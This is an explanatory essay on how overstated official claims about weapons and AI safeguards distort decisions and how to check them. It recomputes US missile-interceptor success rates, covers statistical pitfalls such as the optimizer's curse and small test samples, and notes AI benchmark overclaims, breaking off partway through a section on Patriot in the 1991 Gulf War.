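# Overstated official claims about weapons and AI safeguards: how they affect decisions and how to check them

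## What a capability claim says and how a decision comes to rest on it

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a stated task, or prevent a stated harm, under some conditions. Governments make such claims about missile defences, armies about their strikes, and technology companies about their AI models and safeguards. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from causing harm or helping someone cause it. Other people then act on these claims. A legislature may fund a weapon, a commander may move troops under its protection, and a company may release a model to the public. Few of these people can run the tests themselves, and they often receive only one sentence with a percentage in it.

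Here, an official is anyone who speaks for a government, an armed force or an agency, or for a company about its own product. An overclaim is a capability claim that goes beyond the evidence available when it was made, whether the official overstated it deliberately or by mistake. Later events do not determine whether a claim was an overclaim. If officials praise a shield based only on two easy trials, they have overclaimed even if it later performs well in a war.

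The US Department of Defense's *DOD Architecture Framework Version 2.02* defines a capability as "the ability to achieve a desired effect under specified standards and conditions". The standards and conditions are therefore part of a capability claim, but speeches and press releases tend to state only the effect.

### Lies, bluffs and lost conditions

People who discover an overclaim often call it a lie, but they usually cannot know that it is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement one believes to be false to another person with the intention that they believe it. A leader who sincerely but wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has made an honest error. An official can also deceive without lying by choosing a true statement that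 will mislead, which philosophers call a palter. For example, the statement that a weapon hit the target in its last three tests may be accurate and still give listeners a false idea of how the weapon would perform in a war.

A government that bluffs is trying to make an opponent act on an exaggerated idea of its strength. Some bluffs are lies, such as announcing missiles that the government knows do not exist. Parading dummy missiles is not a lie under the definition used here, because it involves no statement. The government's own parliament and allies are exposed to the bluff too, and may base budgets or plans on it.

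A statement that was accurate, or at least faithful to its source, can mislead when somebody repeats it without its conditions. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier saying that Iraq could have chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes. A year later, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found in *Iraqi weapons of mass destruction* that the 45 minutes referred to battlefield munitions and their movement on the battlefield, and that the dossier should have explained this. The committee also found that nobody had "sexed up" the document. The omission misled even people inside the government. Tony Blair, the prime minister, said he learned only after the war that the claim meant battlefield weapons, as Press Gazette reported. A review under Lord Butler also concluded that the validity of the reporting behind the claim had come into question, according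 to Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament.

Someone judging a claim before a decision does not need to know which of these happened. Intent matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, but an outsider can often check whether the claim went beyond what the evidence supported without knowing the intent.

### Seven questions

Answering seven questions makes a capability claim testable. Suppose a defence minister tells parliament, "Our new jammer stops 95% of hostile drones." The minister, the jammer and the trial file below are invented.

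| Question | What the sentence leaves open | What the trial file shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Prototype or production model, and who operates it | Two prototypes, with the manufacturer's engineers at the controls |
| Which task? | "Stops" could mean destroys, turns back or delays | Breaking the radio link between a small drone and its pilot |
| Under what conditions? | Weather, numbers, what the attacker does to get through | Daylight, one drone at a time, on a frequency the crew knew beforehand |
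| By what measure? | What counts as a success | The drone left its planned path within 60 seconds |
| Out of how many attempts? | The denominator, meaning the set of attempts against which one counts successes | 24 launches; the manufacturer discarded four in which the drone got through, blaming range equipment, and counted 19 successes in the other 20 |
| As of what date? | Whether the threat has changed since | Two years ago; opponents now also fly drones that follow a stored route with no radio link |
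| On whose evidence? | Who measured, and who checked | The manufacturer's summary; the ministry never saw the raw data |

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that two years ago the manufacturer's engineers broke the radio link of single small drones, in daylight and on a known frequency, in 19 of the 20 launches they counted. Including the four discarded launches lowers the rate to 19 in 24, or 79%. Even without them the sample is small, and a standard 95% confidence interval around 19 in 20 runs from about 75% to just under 100%. The trial's age is a bigger problem than these numbers, because a jammer has no link to break on a drone that flies without one, and the trial supports no success rate against such drones.

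Some answers will be secret. An official may have good reason not to publish the frequencies a jammer covers, for example, but someone with clearance can still answer the questions in private. If nobody in the chain of approval can answer them, the answers are missing for some reason other than secrecy.

### Four ways a claim outruns its evidence

The most common gap between a claim and its evidence is that the trial covered one task and the claim covers a whole class of them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper about tests of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), discusses an agent that scores 82% on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The score does not show that the agent has 82% of the intended ability, because that conclusion requires evidence that the grading measures the ability. None of the five widely used benchmark set-ups that the paper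 examined had such evidence in a form its method could use.

More testing of the same kind does not close a gap in scope. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Any set of observations fits several descriptions that predict different results in the next case. Good answers to legal questions fit both "can reason about law" and "can answer legal questions when someone supplies the text". The jammer's 19 successes fit "stops drones" and "breaks a known radio link" equally well, and a hundred more launches of the same sort would not distinguish between them.

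Claims that something cannot happen are the broadest. A developer who says that a model cannot help with a dangerous task is claiming that it cannot help however it is asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the test examples and prompts used, which makes such a claim hard to prove with high confidence.

Conditions can also be easier in tests than in real use. The same report gives two reasons why benchmarks often fail to predict how AI systems perform in the world. Evaluators rely on automated tests in controlled settings, and many models may have trained on data from the benchmarks themselves. The element most often missing from weapons tests is an enemy who uses countermeasures, such as decoys released beside a warhead, and chooses when to attack. An operational test is meant to recreate this, with realistic conditions and an opponent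 who tries to defeat the system.

Results can be counted favourably without changing the test. The jammer's manufacturer did this by discarding launches, and averaging can have the same effect. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public AI leaderboards, where the model with the best average score is called "state of the art". In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the higher-scoring model lacked at least one thing readers would assume from that label: a lead of meaningful size, a lead across most tasks, or a lead that survives the removal of one dataset. Often the whole advantage came from a few unusual datasets. The label can therefore overstate a model's lead even when every published score is correct.

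Finally, officials describe plans as present fact. "The system protects the capital" may refer to one working battery out of six on order. Similarly, some claims rest on a system's design instead of on measurement. According to Reynolds, sellers of AI legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented facts and citations) on the grounds that the tools looked up documents before answering. When researchers tested the tools, they found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

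### From the claim to the decision

A decision rarely rests on the test itself. Between the two stands a chain of steps, often the work of different people. In Reynolds's example a model scores well on a benchmark, so people credit it with general reasoning; they expect a product built on it to do professional work; they expect human reviewers to catch the remaining errors; and on the strength of projected savings somebody authorises its use. Reynolds's main point is that good evidence for each step does not add up to good evidence for the chain. In symbols, with Warr(C) meaning that step C has enough support for its declared use:

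Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

In the reasoning that leads from a capability claim to a decision, the conclusion of each step has to match the starting point of the next in object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Where any of these differs, someone has to provide evidence that justifies moving from one step to the next.

Suppose that, besides the jammer trial, the army has a sound study showing that bases with jammers lost fewer vehicles. If those bases also had nets and guns, or used a different model of jammer, the two studies have little in common except the word "jammer", and neither shows that buying this jammer will save vehicles. They may still seem to support each other, and there may be no single office that can notice the gap, because the manufacturer holds one study and the army the other. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe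 enough for a stated use, at least puts in writing how the pieces of evidence are meant to connect.

Whether an overclaim does harm depends on the decision threshold, the level of performance at which the better choice changes from one option to another. Suppose a shield costs 30 and guards against an attack that has a probability of 0.5 and would do 100 in damage. Without the shield, the expected loss is 0.5 × 100 = 50. With a shield that stops a share *e* of attacks, the buyer pays 30 and still expects to lose 0.5 × (1 − *e*) × 100, for a total of 80 − 50*e*. The two totals are equal when *e* is 0.6, so the shield is worth buying only if it stops more than 60% of attacks. In general, the threshold is the cost of the shield divided by the product of the attack's probability and its damage.

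| Share of attacks stopped | Expected cost with the shield | Expected cost without it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 31.5 | 50 | Buy |
| 80% | 40 | 50 | Buy |
| 60% | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| 50% | 55 | 50 | Do not buy |

A buyer who believes the 97% success rate that American officials have given for their long-range missile interceptors expects to gain 18.5. If the true rate is 50%, the buyer loses 5, and the overclaim has changed the decision. If the true rate is 80%, the buyer still gains 10 and would have bought anyway.

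The overclaim can still do harm in the 80% case. Planners who trusted the 97% expected an average of 1.5 in damage from attacks that got through, but they face 10, so they may have built too few shelters. The threshold also changes when there is another option. Suppose a cheaper shield costs 20 and stops 70% of attacks, for an expected cost of 35, including damage. It is better than the expensive shield at its true 80% (40) but worse than it at the claimed 97% (31.5). The expensive shield now has to stop more than 90% of attacks to be the better choice, so the same overclaim changes the decision. Anyone tracing the effect of a claim therefore has to find out what other options were available.

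The sums are also crude because they treat a loss of 100 as exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, which few governments would accept when the loss is a city. And they hold the probability of attack fixed, although a government that trusts its shield may take risks that make an attack more likely.

### How overclaims arise without lying

Much of the research on inflated official forecasts concerns railways, tunnels and opera houses. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, distinguishes two sources of inflation. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate and systematic distortion of information for a purpose, such as winning funds. Flyvbjerg quotes an engineer who told a consultant, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Optimism bias is an unconscious tendency to expect too much of one's own plans, which the *Report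 for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls self-deception.

In 2003, Flyvbjerg and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman disagreed about why projects fail. Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo blamed optimism, while Flyvbjerg blamed forecasts deliberately distorted to get projects started. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both causes operate and that the mix depends on pressure. In their view, optimism dominates when little is at stake, but when a minister must have the project, misrepresentation becomes the main cause, with optimism still present.

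*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) adds a second factor, feedback. Weather forecasters learn daily whether they were right and gain nothing by slanting the forecast, so their errors show little bias. Owners of small firms have every reason to judge their prospects honestly but little practice at it, and a third of them rate their own success as certain although over 80% of such ventures fail. Errors are largest where feedback is poor and incentives are bad. Rail projects, which compete for grants, overran their budgets by about twice as much as road projects, which mostly draw on block funding. In a study of 234 traffic forecasts, people named deliberate slanting as a main cause of error for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects.

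Missile shields and AI safeguards seem at least as prone to overstated claims as railways. A shield may never face the attack it was designed for, and budgets or sales depend on what people believe about it. This comparison is an inference from measurements of railway costs and passenger numbers, which support the mechanism but don't show how much claims about weapons are overstated.

Overclaiming can also happen without anyone being biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if people make unbiased estimates of the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than estimated. Some estimates are too high by chance, and those options are more likely to be picked. In their illustration, which the EA Forum reproduces, three options have exactly equal value, and the highest estimate exceeds the true value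 by 0.85 standard errors on average (a standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate). With a standard error of 10, the chosen option looks on average about 8.5 better than it is.

In the shield example, three designs each stop 56.5% of attacks, and honest engineers estimate each rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points, roughly what 25 trials would give. On average, the highest of the three estimates will be 65%. The ministry announces that figure, which is above the 60% threshold, and buys a shield that isn't worth its price.

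The effect shrinks as the options differ more, though more slowly than the paper first reported. In their *Correction to* the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the wrong figures to an error in their simulation. When the true values lie one standard error apart, the winner is overrated by 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 first printed, and choosing the highest estimate picks the best option 73% of the time. When they lie two standard errors apart, the winner is overrated by 0.21 standard errors and the best option is picked 92% of the time. Picking the highest estimate is still a sensible way to choose, as *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses, but the winner's estimate should not be taken at face value.

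Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", which means moving each estimate towards what one would have expected before the test. If comparable shields stop 50% of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a new one stops 70% in testing, with a standard error of 10 points, the average and the test result get equal weight and the adjusted estimate is 60%.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, replied to Flyvbjerg that choosing projects by their forecasts produces overruns even when the forecasts are unbiased, so a pattern of overruns cannot prove deceit. They illustrated this with 461 candidate road and rail investments in Sweden, adding random errors to the costs and benefits and selecting the 100 that then looked best. The stronger the competition for selection, the further the chosen projects fall short of their forecasts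 on average. They also accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

The two sides also disagree about how much damage results. Flyvbjerg holds that the projects that look best on paper turn out worst. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, the selected projects still do better than the average candidate, however noisy the forecasts, as long as the forecasts are unbiased before selection. Flyvbjerg's claim is more plausible where promoters write their own forecasts and some are bolder than others, because the ranking then partly measures boldness. A weapon's shortfall does not by itself show that anybody lied. An investigator would need further evidence, such as internal estimates that differ from the published ones.

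### Overclaimed danger and understatement

Officials can overclaim a threat as easily as a defence. The 45-minute claim was about what an enemy could do, and the same seven questions apply to it. Overstating a threat can make a defence look worth buying when it isn't, even if every claim about the defence is true. If the true probability of attack is 0.4, the shield has to stop more than 75% of attacks to be worth its cost of 30. If officials put the probability at 0.8, the threshold appears to be 37.5%, and a shield that stops half of attacks looks like a good purchase when it is a bad one.

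Understatement can also lead to bad decisions. A buyer who believes that the 80% shield works only 50% of the time turns it down and forgoes an expected saving of 10. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes a similar problem in research on language software, where scholars reacting against hype played down the field's successes. Bowman argued that this led to false statements about what the best systems could not do, damaged the credibility researchers needed to deal with existing harms such as biased screening of job applications, and left people less prepared for the effects of stronger systems. An official who understates what an AI model can do may, in the same sentence, overstate how safe it is.

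## Recomputing a success rate: American long-range missile interceptors

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is the only defence the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have ranges above 5,500 km. It consists of 44 interceptors in silos, 40 in Alaska and four in California, and the radars, satellites and computers that guide them. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists, describes how the system is meant to work. Satellites and radars detect a launch within about a minute. The missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, then it releases its warhead, which coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes alongside spent rocket parts and any decoys. Radars track these objects while crews launch interceptors towards the warhead's predicted position.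 Each interceptor is a rocket carrying a 1.4-metre-long kill vehicle, which destroys its target by colliding with it. About a minute before impact, the kill vehicle's infrared sensors detect the objects as points of light. Its computer compares them with stored data on the warhead's expected appearance, selects one, and fires small thrusters to steer into its path.

*GMD Testing Update (February 27, 2020)*, a post on the physicist George Lewis's blog Mostly Missile Defense, lists more than 60 official statements about the interceptor system's effectiveness. In March 2003, before any interceptor was in its silo, an undersecretary of defence put the system's effectiveness "in the 90% range". On 1 December 2010 Patrick O'Reilly, then head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the probability of stopping an Iranian missile aimed at New York was "well in the high 90s". The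 system had been tested once that year and had missed its target, and it missed again two weeks later.

Most of these statements came with no working. Three figures, of 88%, 97% and 100%, can be recomputed.

### 88%: leaving out the early failures

In June 2002 Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who then ran the agency, presented a slide on tests of "hit-to-kill" weapons, which destroy missiles by collision. The agency had counted 41 tests since 1983. In 25 of them the interceptor reached the "endgame", the last phase, when it looks for the target and homes in on it. It hit the target in 22 of those 25, or 88%. Kadish blamed many of the other failures on engineering problems. A year earlier he had told Congress that the feasibility of missile defence "should not be in question".

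A city under attack gains nothing from an interceptor that fails early instead of late. The success rate of a whole attempt is the share of interceptors that reach the endgame multiplied by the share of those that then hit:

25/41 × 22/25 = 22/41, or 0.61 × 0.88 = 0.54

The success rate was therefore 54% by the agency's own count. *An Assessment of the Missile Defense Agency's "Endgame Success" Argument* (Lewis and Gronlund, 2002) found that the slide also left out a failure. The army had planned to fire two Patriot interceptors at two separate missiles. One struck its target without destroying it and the other never launched, but the slide listed them as a single failed test. Counting both failures gives 22 hits in 42, or 52%.

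Lewis and Gronlund also went through public accounts of the tests and found six more that had failed in the endgame under Kadish's own definition. In a 1983 test, for example, the sensor's cooling system malfunctioned. The agency did not count this as an endgame failure, but it did count a January 2000 test in which the cooling also failed. Other cases are less clear. Lewis and Gronlund concede that one of them, in which the kill vehicle lost all electrical power on release, is debatable. With all six included, the endgame rate falls to 22 in 31, or 71%. It should arguably be 22 in 32, or 69%, because they also describe the Patriot that struck its target as an endgame failure but do not include it in their endgame total.

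Another problem is that 13 of the 25 endgame tests were of Patriot and its forerunners. Patriot works inside the atmosphere against shorter-range missiles, finds its target by radar and steers by pushing against the air, so its record is almost no evidence of how well a kill vehicle that uses infrared sensors and thrusters will work in space. Lewis and Gronlund counted 27 tests of weapons that resemble the long-range system. Of these, 18 reached the endgame and 11 hit, which is 61% of the endgame tests and 41% of all the tests.

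Officials continued to pool test results from different weapons. After the long-range system hit its target in June 2014, the Defense Department announced the 65th success in 81 hit-to-kill attempts since 2001, a rate of 80%. *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014) pointed out that the long-range system alone had nine hits in 17 attempts by the agency's count, or 53%.

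The 88% is relevant to the narrower question of whether a kill vehicle that gets close to a predictable target can hit it. But few people doubted that, since an American kill vehicle had first done it in 1984. There is also no good reason to excuse engineering faults only when they happen early. According to Lewis and Gronlund, every failure in any phase came from an error or malfunction, because planners had designed each test so that working equipment would succeed. Excusing all such failures would raise the success rate to 100%, regardless of the weapon's real reliability.

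### 97%: counting on independent failures

On 11 October 2017, in a television interview about North Korea, President Donald Trump said that American missiles could "knock out a missile in the air 97 percent of the time". Taken literally, 97 percent is the success rate of one interceptor, and no test record has ever supported that figure. In June 2017, O'Reilly, by then retired, had said that a single interceptor was "at least as good as a coin toss" when the system was set up in 2004.

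The likelier source is a calculation for several interceptors fired at one missile. As Negin (2017), in *Hyping US Missile Defense Capabilities Could Have Grave Consequences*, recounts, the Washington Post's fact-checker traced such claims to four interceptors that each have a 60% chance of hitting. The chance that all four miss is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.026, so the chance of at least one hit is

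1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defence, calculated the same figure differently. It counted five hits in six tests of the versions then in silos, which gave each interceptor a one-in-six chance of missing. Two interceptors would then both miss once in 36 attempts, for a success rate of 97.2%.

The alliance excludes two misses in 2010 from its six tests, saying that those interceptors were development prototypes with a guidance fault that the agency later fixed. But the agency had been putting that version into silos since October 2008 and had ten in place by the end of 2010, according to *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group. Adding the two misses gives five hits in eight tests and lowers the two-interceptor figure to 86%.

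The alliance also applied its rule unevenly. It dropped failures of a design that the agency later changed, but kept three successes of an older version, even though the agency later made about two dozen changes to that version too. The version with those changes missed in its only test. Dropping the three successes as well would leave two hits in three tests.

Both derivations also assume that failures are independent, so that one interceptor's miss reveals nothing about the next one's chances. A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate systems fail together, breaks this assumption. Suppose that in 30% of engagements some flaw defeats every interceptor fired. To keep the overall single-shot rate at 60%, each interceptor must hit 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, of the time in the other engagements. The chance of at least one hit from *n* interceptors is then

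0.7 × [1 − (1 − 0.857)ⁿ]

| Interceptors fired at one warhead | Chance of a hit, independent failures | Chance of a hit, fatal shared flaw in 30% of engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |
| 4 | 97% | 70% |

Firing ten interceptors would still give only 70%. The 30% is an illustration, since nobody has published a measured value, but shared flaws have turned up in this system. In December 2010, vibration from a kill vehicle's own thrusters upset its guidance unit. This was a design fault, so every copy could have had it. The previous test, that January, had failed because workers left out a locking wire, and that failure probably hid the guidance fault. Union of Concerned Scientists researchers found that signs of the vibration problem went back to 2001 and had appeared in nine tests, but engineers had attributed them to electromagnetic interference.

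In a second case, in July 2013, a kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket. The agency blamed a leaking battery and announced a fix for all its interceptors. Grego notes that the problem had not appeared in earlier, less demanding tests. Another Pentagon office doubted the diagnosis because ground tests had not reproduced the battery failure.

Commanders could reduce the risk by firing different versions together, since a flaw in only one version would not affect the others. This would not help if the radars that guide them all were faulty, or if none of the kill vehicles could distinguish a decoy from a warhead.

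### 100%: four tests since 2014

In Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025), two interceptors fail to stop a missile heading for Chicago, and the fictional secretary of defence is furious that $50 billion has bought a coin toss. The Missile Defense Agency objected in an internal memo dated 16 October 2025, which Bloomberg Government revealed in *Pentagon Frets Over 'A House of Dynamite' Doomsday Scenario* (2025). A letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2025) quotes the memo's main claim, that the interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". The senator asked the Pentagon which data supported this claim.

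The public record makes it possible to recompute the success rate. The agency tested prototypes ten times between October 1999 and February 2005, with five hits and five misses. The table shows every attempt since then to hit a target with a production interceptor. It combines the Union of Concerned Scientists' history with the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record*. "First", "second" and "third" refer to successive versions of the kill vehicle.

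| Date | Kill vehicle | Result | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2006 | First | Disputed | Glancing blow; no decoys |
| 28 September 2007 | First | Hit | No decoys |
| 5 December 2008 | First | Hit | Decoys failed to deploy |
| 31 January 2010 | Second | Miss | Missing locking wire; radar also failed |
| 15 December 2010 | Second | Miss | Vibration upset the guidance unit |
| 5 July 2013 | First, refurbished | Miss | Did not separate from its rocket |
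| 22 June 2014 | Second, modified | Hit | First production interceptor to hit a target accompanied by decoys |
| 30 May 2017 | Third | Hit | First ICBM-class target |
| 25 March 2019 | Two interceptors | Hit | First time two interceptors engaged one target |
| 11 December 2023 | Third, on an upgraded rocket | Hit | Intermediate-range target |

Critics and supporters disagree about only one of these results, that of the 2006 test. The agency's director called the test "a total success" afterward. More than five years later, the Pentagon's director of operational testing told Congress that the interceptor had hit the target without achieving a kill. The agency still counts the test as a success, partly on the grounds that an intercept was not a primary objective.

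The memo's arithmetic is correct. The interceptors hit their targets in all three tests in the decade before the memo, and in all four if "more than a decade" extends back to June 2014. The test before that, in July 2013, was a miss. Any system whose latest test succeeded has a 100% record since its last failure, so the length of the streak matters more than the percentage.

A short streak of hits is weak evidence of a high success rate. If an interceptor's true success rate is *p*, the probability of three hits in a row is *p*³, which is about 5% when *p* is 37%. A 95% lower confidence bound is the rate at which a result at least this good would have a 5% probability, so three hits in three tests support only the claim that the rate is above about 37%. For four hits in four, the bound is the fourth root of 0.05, or about 47%. Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson method, and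 a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, covers it. These bounds are one-sided; a two-sided 95% interval, the kind used earlier for the imaginary jammer, would start lower, at 29% for three hits and 40% for four.

| Tests counted | Hits | Observed rate | Rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 since 1999, agency's scoring | 12 | 60% | Above 39% |
| All 20, with 2006 scored as a failure | 11 | 55% | Above 35% |
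| 10 production tests, agency's scoring | 7 | 70% | Above 39% |
| 10 production tests, with 2006 scored as a failure | 6 | 60% | Above 30% |
| 4 since June 2014 | 4 | 100% | Above 47% |
| 3 in the decade before the memo | 3 | 100% | Above 37% |

The perfect streak thus supports a minimum success rate only slightly higher than the mixed record does. The bounds also hold only if the rate stayed the same within each period and the tests were similar, which is doubtful for the longer periods.

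No realistic programme of flight tests could establish the success rates that officials have quoted. By the same calculation, supporting a rate above 90% would take 29 hits in a row, and a rate above 97% would take 99. The agency has averaged fewer than one test a year since 1999, and each costs $200 million to $300 million, so 29 tests would take more than 30 years and cost at least $5.8 billion.

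The film's double miss is compatible with all of this. If each interceptor has an independent 60% chance of hitting, two will both miss 16% of the time. In the shared-flaw example, both miss 31% of the time. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim, defended the film as accurate, while an unnamed military official backed the memo and called the test results "very, very good". The coin toss is close to the 55% success rate across all tests since 1999, but neither that figure nor the memo's 100% measures what would happen in an attack. The physicist Laura Grego, who has followed the system for years, made this point in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (Grego, 2025), calling the film's attack unrealistically simple because it involves one missile and no apparent decoys.

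### Test conditions and a real attack

Differences between test and war conditions can matter more than the number of tests. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot had hit all 17 of its missile targets in tests, according to Lewis and Gronlund. By the calculation above, that supports a success rate over about 84%. In the war, Patriot destroyed few if any of Iraq's missiles. Unlike the test targets, these missiles broke apart and swerved on their way down.

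For the long-range system, the most important difference between tests and a real attack is countermeasures. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon coated in aluminium follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can make balloons that look like the warhead, or hide the warhead inside one of them. The decoys in American tests have been much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers programmed the interceptor beforehand to use that difference to tell them apart, according to the American Physical Society panel. In the first test, in 1999, the kill vehicle initially failed to detect the warhead and found it only after picking up a large decoy balloon nearby. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures.

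Test crews have also had more warning than they could count on in a war. According to Grego's analysis in Negin's article, operators in the May 2017 test knew roughly when and where the target would launch, its expected path and how it would appear on their sensors. The agency's director nevertheless called the test "exactly the scenario we would expect to occur during an operational engagement". In every successful test the target was in sunlight, which makes it easier to see. The only night-time attempt, in 2002, failed before the kill vehicle could search for its target.

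No test has involved more than one attacking missile. The panel expects crews to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. At four interceptors per object, ten missiles without decoys would use up 40 of the 44 interceptors. If each missile also carried one convincing decoy, the crews would need 80.

### The physicists' study

The American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, published a panel's study in February 2022 and revised it three years later. The panel asked whether existing or planned systems could, within 15 years, protect the United States from a single North Korean ICBM or from ten launched in quick succession. It did not consider the more sophisticated arsenals of Russia and China, or manoeuvring and multiple warheads.

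Even for this limited attack, the panel concluded that no system developed so far had "been shown to be effective against realistic ICBM threats". Its reasons included decoys and the system's dependence on a few large radars, which an enemy could attack or blind by exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude. The panel also examined interceptors in orbit that would strike missiles while their engines were still burning. It calculated that at least 1,600 would be needed to defend against a single solid-fuelled North Korean missile, and about 16,000 against ten.

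The study's panel accepted that the ground-based system may offer some protection against one missile or a few with simple countermeasures. The panel's evidence on decoys is indirect because North Korea has not demonstrated countermeasures on a long-range missile, although American intelligence judges that it has probably developed them.

The system's critics are also a fairly small group, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may look. Grego co-chaired the panel and works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, where Gronlund also worked. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against 'realistic' ICBM threats* noted that several panel members were known for supporting nuclear arms control. But the record of hits and misses doesn't depend on these critics, because the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's list matches theirs except for the 2006 test.

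### The replies

Defenders of the system say that old failures are a poor guide to today's interceptors. They have a good case for setting aside the prototypes, and the agency redesigned the part that failed in December 2010. By the agency's scoring, all three misses by production interceptors came in the first six of the ten tests. If the success rate had never changed, all three would come that early by chance one time in six, or 7% of the time if the 2006 test counts as a fourth miss. The interceptors have therefore probably improved, but the four later tests are too few to show by how much.

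The public record of intercepts does not yet reflect further improvements. The agency's current director, Collins (2026), told Congress that the agency had recently made the interceptors better at telling warheads from other objects, and that the military had accepted a new radar in Alaska. The latest listed intercept, in December 2023, came before both. Collins expects a new interceptor with several kill vehicles to enter service in 2030, after flight tests in 2028 and 2029.

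The agency also replies that its recent tests were harder. Its spokesman told Breaking Defense in 2022 that the system had faced two ICBM targets in "operationally realistic scenarios" since 2017. Both targets used countermeasures, and the interceptors destroyed them. Outsiders can confirm the dates, the number of interceptors and the class of target, but not how closely the decoys resembled the warhead, because the agency has kept such details secret since May 2002. The Pentagon's testing office, which has access to those details, has credited the system only with handling "simple countermeasures".

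The Daily Signal summarised a letter in which the analyst Rebeccah Heinrichs and Henry Obering, who ran the agency when it called the 2006 test a total success, answered the charge that the tests were rigged. They argued that crews would have some warning in a real attack too, because the locations of North Korea and Iran are known and intelligence agencies would probably notice preparations. They also argued that enemies would find decoys hard to launch. The agency's own decoys failed to deploy in December 2008, which gives this some support. But some warning is less than knowing the target's path and appearance. If enemies struggle with decoys, that is a reason to expect simpler attacks, but it doesn't show that the system can handle harder ones.

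Obering and Heinrichs added that engineers often learn more from a failed test than from a successful one, so hits and misses are the wrong measure of progress. Judging tests by what engineers learn is a sound way to run a development programme, but it also undercuts the 88% and 100% claims, which rest entirely on counting hits.

The agency relies heavily on simulation because flight tests are few and safety rules prevent it from flying targets along a real attack's whole path. Simulations can cover conditions that no test has tried, but they can reproduce only the faults their designers know about. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites the vibration problem and the missing wire as faults that no model would have revealed. According to the American Physical Society panel, government auditors found in 2018 that the simulations routinely used optimistic models of the system's performance.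 The agency had also built its own models of enemy missiles, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated. Outsiders can check whether the Pentagon's testers have accredited a simulation, but they cannot check its results.

The hardest reply to assess, long made by the agency and its supporters, is that outside scientists rely on data that is outdated and, because of classification, inaccurate. The panel's chair, Frederick Lamb, answered that the study had used current information and everything necessary for general conclusions about technology and policy. Outsiders cannot settle this, but they can look at what the testing office concluded with access to the secret data. In December 2016 the office credited the system with a "limited capability" against small numbers of simple missiles, but said it could not quantify performance because it lacked ground tests backed by accredited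 simulations. It took a more favourable view after the May 2017 test and dropped the word "limited". Trump gave the 97% figure that October. In 2021 the office still judged the simulations insufficient for a quantitative assessment.

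## Checking claims of success made during a war

The organisers of a flight test have radars and high-speed cameras on the range, and they know what they launched and where it should land. In a war, armed forces mostly measure their own performance, using reports from crews and commanders who have reason to hope they succeeded. Debris sinks into the sea or lies in craters that are soon filled in. Governments also have sound reasons for secrecy, because a list of impact points would help an enemy correct its aim and news of failed interceptions could frighten the public. In June 2025, Israeli censorship law prevented journalists in the country from reporting Iranian hits on military bases, according to The Express Tribune (2025). Outsiders may therefore wait months or years before they can check a wartime figure.

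### Patriot in the Gulf War

In early 1991 Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and about 80 came down in or near the two countries. The US Army fired Patriot interceptors at somewhat more than half of them. On 15 February, in a speech at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, President George H.W. Bush gave the system's record as "42 Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). He conceded that not every intercept destroyed the target completely, but then called Patriot "proof positive that missile defense works".

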